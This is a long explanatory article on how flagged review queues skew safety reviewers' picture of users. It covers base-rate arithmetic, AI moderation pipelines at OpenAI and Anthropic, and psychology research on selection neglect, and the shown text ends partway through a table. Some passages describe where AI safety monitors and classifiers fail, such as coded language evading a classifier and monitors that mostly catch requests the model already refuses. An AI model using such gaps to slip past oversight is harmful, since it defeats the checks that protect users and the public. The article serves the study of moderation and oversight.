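# How Seeing Mostly Flagged Content Shapes Safety Reviewers' Picture of Users

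## What do safety reviewers see, and how does it reach them?

Services where people post, message each other or talk with an AI system forbid some uses and pay people to enforce the rules. Social platforms call this work content moderation. Companies that run AI assistants have similar teams, and both kinds of company now use AI models to do part of the judging. Safety reviewers seldom choose their own cases. A post or conversation reaches them after a classifier (a program that scores content for how likely it is to break a rule), a user or a staff member has flagged it as a possible violation. The flagged items waiting for a decision make up the flagged queue.

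*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), drawing on earlier research by Sarah Roberts, describes a typical moderator as working for a contractor in a lower-wage country and judging hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each. Nearly all of these items have been flagged, while ordinary posts such as birthday photos and football arguments go by without any staff member looking at them. After a few months, the moderator has seen a great many examples of what people do online, but they are far from a representative sample. Does seeing mostly flagged posts lead reviewers to think misuse is more common than it is?

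### A post on a social platform

The fullest public account of how content reaches reviewers is *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. It draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. When someone uploads a post, software first compares it with databases of known forbidden material and blocks any copy. Posts that pass usually go live within seconds. Classifiers score them, sometimes before publication, and people who see them can report them.

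If the score is high enough, the system may delete the post without human review, as is common for spam. Other flagged posts wait for a moderator, often still visible to users in the meantime. The queue therefore excludes most harmless posts, which are never flagged, and some of the most obvious violations, which the system has already deleted.

Then comes the ranking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, orders the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Before it worked this way, its reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, and often too much of it on posts that were trivial or clearly within the rules. That was inefficient, but it did give a moderator daily proof that people report harmless things. Ranking by expected harm probably removes a good part of that proof. (The mix may have moved again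 since: Blackwell notes that Meta announced a large cut in automated detection in January 2025.)

How grim the queue looks also depends on how many moderators there are. Ofcom points out that moderators never really clear the backlog, because there are more items with lower classifier scores than items flagged with high confidence, and even more with scores below those. A company that hires more moderators gets through more of the lower-scoring items, so the average item each of them sees may be milder.

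The moderator removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to someone more senior. The decision depends on whether the post is a violation, which means it breaks the written policy, whatever its author intended. Misuse is narrower because it also depends on the author's purpose. Someone who shares footage of a killing to condemn it may commit a violation without misusing anything. An author whose post is removed can normally appeal and add context, and a moderator then reviews the post again.

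### A conversation with an AI assistant

A private conversation with an assistant has no audience to report it, so the review queue relies more on software. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepts reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, but the main route starts with automatic detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocked terms and hash-matching among the tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then assess whatever the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible danger to others. Banned users can appeal.

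Flagged content often goes through a second automatic check before it reaches a human. OpenAI has a model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. This reasoning is slow and uses a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). So in areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the content that touches on the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only that.

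Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has a similar arrangement. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that versions of Claude classify content totaling trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that staff investigate patterns of violations and may warn an account's owner or close the account.

### Who does the reviewing

These two routes lead to moderators and investigators, and investigators see the more extreme selection. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff study the most severe misuse of its models, look for accounts with odd spikes of activity, and watch hacker forums and other places where attackers might gather.

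A red-teamer is a person or a model that deliberately attacks a system to find its failures, so the hostile prompts a red-teamer sees come from the red-teamer, colleagues or an attack program. Anthropic asks outside experts on terrorism, radicalisation and child safety to try its models with difficult prompts. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI used internal, external and automated red-teaming on its Astra model. When OpenAI tested how GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests, it drew them from real traffic and from human red-teaming, and named the two as separate sources. Red-team attacks are not a sample of users, even a distorted one like a moderator's queue, so the number of attacks on file doesn't show how often anyone attacks the system in earnest.

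The remaining group is AI models that receive only what a first filter passes on, as Safety Reasoner does for biology. A model's place in the review process matters more than the kind of software it is. A classifier that runs on all traffic receives ordinary use in its usual proportions, and when Safety Reasoner checks generated images, it works on outputs as they are produced, not just on suspicious ones. A model can also be trained on selected cases. Meta feeds its reviewers' decisions back into its detection technology, and those decisions are largely about posts that had already been flagged.

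### Why ordinary use stays out of sight

The most obvious reason reviewers see mostly flagged content is volume. By late 2021 Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day, Ofcom reports, citing the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Checking those by hand would take 200,000 moderators at 500 items each per day, and checking posts that had raised no suspicion would take more. Blackwell cites a count of 40,000 for Meta's entire safety and security staff. Ofcom names Pornhub and the children's app Lego Life as services where humans screen everything before publication, but it considers the practice rare, costly and likely to annoy users of other services.

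Cost is another reason to show reviewers mostly flagged content, since an hour spent on random holiday photos removes almost nothing harmful. Reviewers' welfare is a less direct reason. The work constantly exposes them to objectionable material, and any limit on how long a person can stand it makes review time scarcer, which gives managers more reason to spend it on the worst cases. But welfare could also be a reason to do the opposite, since a queue with plenty of harmless posts mixed in might be easier to bear.

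For AI assistants, privacy may be the strongest constraint on what reviewers see. Any moderator can open a public post, but by default Anthropic gives its employees no access to consumer conversations with Claude. It makes exceptions when users agree to share a conversation as part of giving feedback, and when enforcing its usage policy requires a review, which only designated trust and safety staff may carry out. Anthropic explains in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that if users let the company train on their chats, a small number of staff involved in model training may also have access, after software has detached the user's identity.

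OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised employees and contractors to read user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access. Some people at these companies therefore read ordinary chats for training or support, but the staff who judge misuse mostly open a conversation because it was flagged. For child sexual abuse, OpenAI says its human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it.

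Business customers often have stricter terms, and these changed several times in 2026. Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. In June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for organisations with such agreements, and this is still the default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read the stored data, for instance after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

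Many customers in regulated industries objected, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI had previewed its own version in August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity but not the conversation that triggered it, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

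For these customers, then, a provider's safety staff may have a tally of alerts and no way to check them. Anthropic itself says that a person looking at a flag adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. That knowledge will now build up with the customer. (Anthropic also has Clio, a tool that summarises conversations by topic without staff reading them.)

### Counting violations

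Measuring how far a queue misleads reviewers requires a few quantities that are easy to confuse. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 posts and one classifier.

| | Violations | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of a stated population that is in violation, here 100 of 10,000 posts, or 1%.
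- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are violations: 80 of 278, about 29%.
- **Recall** is the share of all violations that get a flag: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that get a flag by mistake: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- **The base rate** is the prevalence in the group from which a case comes, before anyone knows anything about the case itself. For a post drawn at random it is 1%. For a post drawn from the queue it is 29%.

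Although the false positive rate is only 2%, 71% of the queue is harmless because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. A classifier tuned for high recall, like the ones OpenAI puts in front of Safety Reasoner, generally also lets more harmless material through. The rise in the harmful share, from 1% of all posts to 29% of the queue, is a selection effect, a difference between a sample and its population caused by how the sample was chosen.

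A moderator sees only the top row, the flagged content. If the moderator's decisions are correct, a day of them is enough to calculate the precision of the flags. Calculating recall, the false positive rate or the prevalence also requires numbers from the unflagged row, which nobody reads.

Prevalence also depends on whether it is measured in posts, views or users. Suppose each harmless post in the table gets 100 views, while each violation gets 10 before it disappears. Violations are still 1% of posts, but only 0.1% of views (1,000 of 991,000). Suppose also that 2,000 people wrote the posts. The share of users who broke a rule could then be 0.5%, if ten people wrote all the violations, or 5%, if a hundred people wrote one each.

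Published figures differ in the same way. YouTube put violations at 0.08 to 0.10% of views in early 2023. Ofcom calculated from Reddit's data that about 4% of the content created there in 2022 was later removed, including removals by volunteer moderators, who also enforce their own communities' rules. Because one figure counts views and the other counts content, they don't show that Reddit was forty times worse. Facebook (2019) argued for counting views because this includes harmful posts that people saw before removal and those that were never detected. But view counts don't show how many people posted the harmful content, or whether many users saw it or only a few.

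A moderator who comes to believe that a large share of users are abusive has therefore generalized twice, from the queue to all posts and from posts to people. The second generalization is unreliable because a few persistent offenders can account for much of the queue. Moderators need not make either generalization, and they know that the posts in the queue were flagged. Experiments and surveys can test whether this knowledge is enough to keep their estimates accurate, but few have studied reviewers themselves.

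## How different can flagged material be from ordinary use?

In the invented table above, violations made up 1% of posts and 29% of the queue. The gap can be much wider for an AI assistant, because violations may be rarer and a flagged conversation may pass through two filters before anyone reads it.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are violations. A filter with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, applied to every conversation, would flag 800 of the violations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Violations would then make up 7.4% of the 10,790 flagged conversations.

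### Bayes' rule

The general formula behind this count is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after a piece of evidence has come in. Here the evidence is a flag:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above, the share of flagged conversations that are violations is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%. Before filtering, there is 1 violation for every 999 harmless conversations. The filter flags 80% of violations and 1% of harmless conversations, so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 80. Among flagged conversations, the odds are therefore 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12.5.

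If a second filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks only the 10,790 flagged conversations, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, it keeps 720 violations and about 500 harmless conversations. This multiplies the odds of a violation by another 18. The final queue holds about 1,220 conversations, and 59% of them are violations. A reviewer who reads that queue sees violations at about 590 times their true rate, even though both filters are working as specified.

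The same two filters give very different queues when the prevalence changes:

| Prevalence among all conversations | Violations after the first filter | Violations after both filters | Final share compared with prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.7% | 93.6% | 94 times |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 590 times |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 12.6% | 1,259 times |

As violations get rarer, they make up a smaller share of the review queue, but the queue overstates their frequency by a larger factor. Even a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms could therefore greatly overestimate how common violations are.

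Security engineers have worked with this arithmetic for decades. Stefan Axelsson applied it in 2000 to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computer networks, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that his warning still holds. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for spotting malicious computer commands. The model produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later traced them to the low base rate.

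### How real filters compare

The closest real counterpart to this example comes from mental health, so it concerns distress rather than misuse. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. In a blinded review of 600 random conversations, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6, or 1.0%. An AI judge flagged 11 of the 600, including all 6, so these cases made up 54.5% of the flagged conversations. With only six cases, the judge's recall is uncertain and could be as low as 54%.

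Filters for AI misuse can be even more selective. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic that looks for attempts to get information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from Claude. In a month of real traffic from December 2025, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The two filters in the example together flag about one in 820.

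The example assumes that the filters err independently, which is probably too generous. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors scored the same attack attempts. Two classifiers of similar design agreed more closely than they would if their errors were independent. Scores were less correlated when a classifier was paired with a probe, a small detector that reads the assistant's internal activity. If the second filter tends to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations as the first, it removes fewer of them. If it let through 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, violations would make up 19% of the final queue, about 190 times their true rate.

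A filter's false positive rate also depends on what people use the service for. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At the same settings, the monitors flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With a false positive rate of 3.6%, the first filter's precision in the example drops from 7.4% to 2.2%.

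Small tests leave much uncertainty about how many flags are correct. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety filter that flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each of three categories of harm. That result can't rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%, at which only one flag in five would be correct. The harmless cases were built to resemble harm, so the rate might be lower on ordinary traffic. The assumed base rate matters just as much. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for AI monitors, scores them at a base rate of 8% and gives an example in which 44% of flagged queries are malicious. At that rate, a filter with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would produce the 44% figure. At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

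### From conversations to users

Suppose the million conversations come from 200,000 accounts, each belonging to one user, and 50 of those accounts produced all 1,000 violations. Then one in 4,000 users (0.025%) committed a violation. The reviewer's queue would still be 59% violations if 1,000 different users had committed one each.

Even within the queue, counting conversations gives a different picture from counting people. If the 500 or so false flags fall on different users, the final queue contains about 550 accounts, and only 9% of them belong to offenders. A reviewer who sees conversations without account names cannot notice this.

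Flagged material can also involve a larger share of users than of items. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) examined 18 months of comments and found that 0.8% were toxic, while 3.1% of accounts had posted at least one toxic comment. Because a single toxic comment is enough for an account to be counted, a longer period will include more accounts. A user rate therefore needs a stated time period.

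The rule for flagged conversations also applies to flagged people, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works it out for surveillance systems. If a filter judged whole accounts with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 40 of the 50 offenders and about 2,000 other users, so only 2% of the flagged users would be offenders. When the filter judges conversations instead, heavy users are more likely to be falsely flagged. If each harmless conversation carries an independent 1% risk of a false flag, someone with 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

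### Repeat offenders and the clinician's illusion

The 50 offenders may not be equally active. Suppose 10 of them commit 96 violations each and the other 40 commit one each, which again makes 1,000. On average, 96% of the violations in the queue will come from those 10, so a reviewer could see very few from the typical offender, who broke a rule only once.

Some activity on AI services is this concentrated. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied requests for stories in WildChat, most of which have nothing to do with misuse. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of English conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. On Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, ten accounts wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious items,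 according to *Form Without Function* (2026).

A closely related effect in psychology is the clinician's illusion, the mistake of thinking a condition is more chronic than it is. Lilienfeld and Lynn, in *Errors/Biases in Clinical Decision Making*, credit it to Cohen and Cohen (1984). Doctors make this mistake because long-term cases are overrepresented among the patients they see at any one time. Suppose that every year 100 people fall ill for a month and another 100 fall ill for a year. On a typical day, the clinic has about 8 of the short cases and 100 of the long ones, so 92% of its patients have the long illness, although half of the people who fell ill were well again after a month.

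Lilienfeld and Lynn give the example of schizophrenia, which psychologists and psychiatrists believed for decades almost always got worse over time. Controlled studies later found many patients in the community who were stable or improving. The clinicians had mostly been seeing people who kept relapsing. This is a historical account, not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the old belief came from which patients the clinicians saw.

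Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2019) measured a similar difference in prison records from 16 American states, in *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program*. Of the prisoners released in 2000, 43% had not returned to prison by 2014. When the researchers instead counted once each offender who was in prison at some point between 2000 and 2014, 65% never returned. The figures differ because people who go in and out of prison have more chances to appear in any one year's releases. The researchers illustrate this with ten imaginary offenders. The five high-risk offenders serve 19 prison terms between them and the five low-risk offenders serve 5, so a list of prison terms makes high-risk offenders look almost four times as common as low-risk ones.

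A week's moderation queue is a snapshot in the same way. The strength of the effect should depend partly on enforcement, since an account that stays open can keep breaking rules. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations, mentions that the company generally did not remove an account for a single violation. Quick bans would reduce the number of persistent offenders, unless they came back under new names.

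But repeat offenders don't dominate everywhere. Kumar and colleagues sorted Reddit's abusive accounts by behaviour and found that only 4.3% were serial abusers. Occasional abusers, who posted only a few toxic comments each, wrote 71% of all toxic comments, so a moderator there who blamed a small group of serial abusers would be wrong about most of the abuse.

### Three errors

A reviewer can go wrong in at least three separate ways when reasoning from flagged material to users.

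One mistake is to treat the rate of misuse in the queue as the rate in the population, which in the example means taking 0.1% to be 59%. People can make the same mistake with trends. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately set the biology filter so wide that almost all biology queries triggered it and went to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. Anyone who counted each diversion as attempted misuse would have concluded that misuse had fallen sharply, when Anthropic had only changed which queries triggered the filter.

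Reviewers would also be wrong to treat flagged items as typical violations. *WildChat* (2024) reports that 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier marked as toxic were sexual. That share may depend a good deal on what those users wanted, but it also depends on what the classifier looks for and how easily it recognises it. The classifier would be less likely to flag fraud written in polite business English. A reviewer who knew exactly how common violations are could therefore still be wrong about what most of them look like.

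The remaining error is mistaking content for intent. Kumar and colleagues noticed that many Reddit comments with high toxicity scores came from adult communities, where people post explicit pictures and often invite sexual replies. They excluded these communities, which accounted for 3.6% of all comments, because the scores did not fit what people there were doing. *Clio* reports milder cases from Claude, where Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for résumé help, probably because they contained personal details, and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

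In cybersecurity, even a careful reading of a request may not reveal its intent. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved testers do work that it restricts for other users, so a request that is permitted from one account can be a violation from another. People with harmful aims can also disguise their requests as ordinary research, so harmless wording is weak evidence of a harmless purpose when the writer has a reason to hide the real one.

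### Which base rate to use

Reviewers should still start from their queue's rate, which is 59% for a conversation in the final queue, and then move the estimate up or down after reading the conversation. A reviewer who started from 0.1% would be ignoring the evidence from the flags and would probably clear many real violations.

The 59% figure is wrong for conversations that reached the moderator another way. Lilienfeld and Lynn compare a psychiatric ward with a college counselling centre. A newly admitted patient on the ward who has strange beliefs and hallucinations probably has schizophrenia, but the same symptoms are weaker evidence at the counselling centre, where the illness is very rare. A moderator who moves from the final queue to one made up only of first-filter flags should start from 7.4%, even if the conversations look similar.

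An account's history can also justify a different base rate. Kumar and colleagues took Reddit comments above a fixed toxicity score and checked samples by hand. For accounts with at least one extremely high-scoring comment, 72% of the sampled comments were toxic, compared with 29% for other accounts. This comparison slightly overstates the value of account history, since the other accounts by definition had no comments in the highest score range. In general, the best base rate comes from the narrowest group that includes the case and has a reliable count. "Flagged by both filters" is a better group than "all conversations", and "flagged by both filters, about Dungeons & Dragons" is better still if there is a reliable count for it.

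A rule that applies to all users should be judged by the share of all users who break the rules. If the service required an identity check for every account, it would inconvenience 199,950 users who broke no rule in order to reach 50 who did, or 3,999 for each offender. A manager who judged by the final queue would see 500 harmless conversations beside 720 violations and might think most of the burden would fall on offenders.

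A filter can still be justified when hardly anyone attempts misuse. Anthropic knew that its original biology filter would frustrate many legitimate users, but went ahead because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. That argument depends on how bad the worst case would be. It would be a much weaker argument to conclude from the number of users flagged that biology users are often dangerous.

Rhodes and colleagues make the same distinction for prisons. The rate for one year's releases helps officials judge the risk that group poses, while the rate that counts each offender once is better for judging how the justice system performs over time.

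### What the queue leaves out

The first filter in the example misses 200 violations and the second discards another 80, so the reviewer sees 720 of the 1,000. A count of confirmed violations is therefore too low, even though the rate in the queue is far higher than the rate across all conversations. The 200 missed by the first filter are among 989,210 unflagged conversations, about one in every 4,900, so anyone is unlikely to find them by chance.

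A filter that catches some kinds of violation more often than others also distorts the mix of violations in the queue. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 violations are obvious and 200 are subtle, and the first filter catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. It flags 760 obvious violations and 40 subtle ones, so overall recall is still 80%, but subtle violations make up only 5% of those flagged, compared with 20% of all violations. A reviewer who sees this queue might reasonably ask for better tools against obvious violations, which the filter already handles well.

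Anthropic found similarly uneven gaps when it used Clio to compare its classifiers' flags with a separate model's ratings of how concerning conversations were. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group asking for extremely sexual and violent novels, but only 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The model that produced the ratings could also be wrong, so these results are more useful as leads for further investigation than as exact miss rates.

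In the study of Ash, an AI judge followed by clinicians searched a random sample of 20,000 conversations and found 80 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the safety classifier had not flagged. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was, and the classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code. This is again a case of distress, not misuse, but people trying to get around a filter have at least as much reason to invent a code.

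Monitors may also be more likely to miss the requests that matter most, which are the ones the assistant answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that, on one set of test requests, monitors were 1.1 to 3.2 times as likely to catch a request the assistant refused as one it answered. If the same is true of real traffic, a queue built from such monitors will contain a larger share of failed attempts than the traffic itself does.

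Some misuse can't appear in a conversation queue, however good the filter is. Clio once picked out a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policy, but staff looked into the accounts, found them working together in a way the policy forbids, and removed them.

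## Do people allow for the way their sample was chosen?

Since at least 1980, psychologists and economists have studied whether people who know a sample is unusual allow for that when they judge the population it came from. Their participants were generally volunteers, not professional content reviewers.

For *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had people read a hardship story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was atypical. According to a short summary in *Biased sampling*, both groups gave less favourable ratings than a control group. In another experiment, viewers generalised from one prison guard to guards as a group, even when the researchers had told them he was atypical.

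The warning told people that the guard was unusual, but not what ordinary guards were like. Moderators similarly know that flagged posts are unusual, but not how unusual. The comparison is loose, though, because a moderator sees thousands of posts, many of them harmless, rather than one memorable person.

News pictures are another selected sample. Easton (2016), in *Welfare Queens or Undeserving Poor?*, cites Martin Gilens's count of the people pictured in stories about poverty in three American news magazines. African Americans made up 53.4% of the poor people pictured, but averaged only 29.3% of poor Americans between 1967 and 1992. Easton uses the 1980 experiments to argue that readers will come to believe most poor people are black, but she also quotes researchers who saw little direct evidence that these portrayals affect public opinion.

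### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. *How We Use Our Expectations*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of people who overestimate crime in their own area because local crimes are easy to recall. Similarly, a moderator who remembers one horrifying video better than fifty harmless posts might overestimate how common violations are, even within the queue.

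Neglecting selection is a different mistake, and even someone with a perfect memory can make it. In the first invented example, a moderator who remembered every flagged post would know that 29% of them were violations, but if they guessed 29% for all posts, they would be 29 times too high. A written log of decisions would help with availability but would not correct this error.

To separate the two mistakes, researchers could ask reviewers to estimate the share of violations in their own queue and in the whole service. If reviewers overestimate the share in their queue, the problem is probably memory or attention. If they get the queue right but give a similar figure for the whole service, they are not allowing for how the queue was selected.

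### Samples chosen by outcome

Suppose someone wants to know what share of flagged posts are violations. Checking a random sample of flagged posts would give roughly the right answer, 29%. But suppose they instead collect 50 known violations and 50 harmless posts, then look up which were flagged. With the same classifier, 40 of the violations and one of the harmless posts would be flagged. Violations would then make up 98% of the flagged posts in the collection, because they are half of the collection but only 1% of all posts.

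In *A sampling approach to biases in conditional probability judgments*, Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (2000) tested whether people allow for the way their sample was chosen. Participants gathered examples and estimated how likely a rare event was when a particular sign was present. Their estimates were quite accurate when they sampled by the sign, as in checking random flagged posts. When they sampled by the event itself, their samples contained far too many cases of it and their estimates were too high.

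The estimates were less biased than the samples, so people did not simply repeat what they had seen. Even so, Fiedler and colleagues concluded that people read their samples fairly accurately but do not understand how their own way of sampling limits what they can infer. Two further experiments supported this explanation. Participants chose how to sample in one, and directly judged whether different sampling methods were appropriate in the other.

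A moderator could make this mistake about types of user. Suppose new accounts wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 posts in the example, including 70 of the 100 violations. Only 3.5% of their posts were violations, but a moderator who saw only the violations might conclude that new accounts are mostly abusive. To work out how often new accounts break the rules, the moderator would also need to know how many posts those accounts wrote in total.

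### Evidence that stays out of sight

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) gave participants the information they needed to correct for selection. They estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others if necessary so that they saw at least three more. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

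In one round, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a participant should have expected them to average 70. Including them gives a best estimate of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110.

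Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference, since the numbers were on the screen. Most participants also had the necessary arithmetic skills, as almost 80% could say what numbers above or below 100 would average.

Enke scored answers from 0, for allowing fully for the hidden numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. Selection raised the typical score by 0.4 to 0.6. Only about half the participants answered consistently enough to show a stable approach, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely, rather than correcting partway. If reviewers behave the same way, a team's average estimate could be moderately wrong because some members are right and others are very wrong.

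Experience did not help much. Some participants first did six similar tasks and learned the correct answer after each round, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as the others. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw the answers of two people who had received the same selected information, and most kept their own answer. Moderators who share a queue may have even less reason to question one another's estimates, since they may all agree.

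Enke also tested a version in which the computer hid numbers at random. Participants had no selection to correct for, but they still needed to count each missing number as 100, its expected value. Many again averaged only the numbers they could see. This suggests that participants often did not think of the hidden numbers at all, which is a simpler failure than misunderstanding selection.

Selected evidence can also make people too optimistic. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied a game in which people learned from the outcomes of other players' investments. They found strong selection neglect, which was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. More sophisticated players turn down more bad projects, so the investments they make look better than the full range of projects. Similarly, the better a filter is at picking out bad content, the less a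 moderator's queue resembles the full range of content.

### When people do adjust

*Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues that people cannot understand and control for how their samples arise. Some of Enke's results are more encouraging. A hint that told people to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown, but gave no new facts about them, reduced the median neglect score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30.

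Making the arithmetic easier also helped. In one comparison, the visible numbers were either mixed, such as 104, 128 and 150, or all 130. Every hidden number in the tasks analysed was 70, so correcting for selection was equally easy in both versions, but participants neglected the hidden numbers less when the visible ones were all 130. They also did better when they had to average two numbers instead of six. The median neglect score was zero in both easier versions.

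Judging a hostile post in an unfamiliar dialect takes much more thought than working out a simple average, so reviewers may have little attention left for what is missing from the queue. Giving them more time would probably not be enough on its own. Enke found that people who took longer neglected the hidden numbers slightly less, but the relationship was weak. If the extra time caused the improvement, going from complete neglect to full correction would take about four more minutes per task, whereas participants spent 48 seconds on average.

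In some tasks, people adjust when they learn why someone chose the examples. Lawson (2009) ran two experiments on how people generalise a new property from a few animals to others. Participants readily extended the property to other animals when the examples had been chosen for their category, such as being robins, and then turned out to have it. They generalised much more narrowly when the examples had been chosen because they had the property.

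Goswami and Hayes (2023) explain in *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning* that Bayesian reasoning predicts this difference. If a search for animals with the property finds only robins, that is some evidence that other animals lack it. But deciding which animals share a property differs from estimating how common misuse is, so the result only shows that people can take selection into account.

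General warnings have a mixed record. A 1994 review by Wilson and Brekke, quoted in *Overcoming Bias*, found that telling people about a possible bias removed it in some studies but not in others. A reminder that "these posts were flagged" might therefore help some reviewers and do little for the rest.

The research literature may also give too bleak a picture of human judgement. Funder notes that researchers are disproportionately likely to cite studies of error. Someone who reads only the best-known experiments therefore also sees a selected sample.

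### Toxic comments and the people who write them

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about online behaviour. Across three studies, 1,090 American adults read how Kumar and colleagues had counted toxic Reddit accounts, including the definition they used, and then guessed the result. On average, they guessed that 43% of users had posted a severely toxic comment, according to the paper's summary (its detailed comparison gives a pooled average of 41%). Kumar and colleagues had measured 3.1% over 18 months.

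Participants made a similar mistake about Facebook. They thought 47% of its users had shared false news, but the measured figure was 8.5%. They also thought 37% had posted ten or more false articles, when fewer than 0.5% had.

Lee and colleagues argue that people mistake a large amount of harmful content for a large number of harmful users, much as in the clinician's illusion. In the first study, participants thought that accounts with at least one toxic comment had written 38% of everything on Reddit, close to the measured 33%. The researchers suggest that people may judge the amount of toxic content fairly accurately but attribute it to too many users.

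That interpretation probably goes too far. The 33% includes the harmless comments from those accounts, and Kumar and colleagues' figures imply that only about 2% of what those accounts wrote was toxic, so the question did not test whether people knew how much content was toxic. The answers do show that participants underestimated how active these accounts were. On Reddit, the accounts produced about 11 times as much content as their share of users would suggest, while participants' guesses implied only 2.6 times as much.

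The size of the overestimate also depends on what counts as severely toxic. The classifier's score estimates what share of people would see a comment that way, and the original count required a score of at least 0.9. Lee and colleagues recalculated the measured share with lower thresholds and compared it with the pooled guess of 41%:

| Minimum score | Accounts with at least one such comment | Gap between guess and count |
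|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 38 points |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 28 points |
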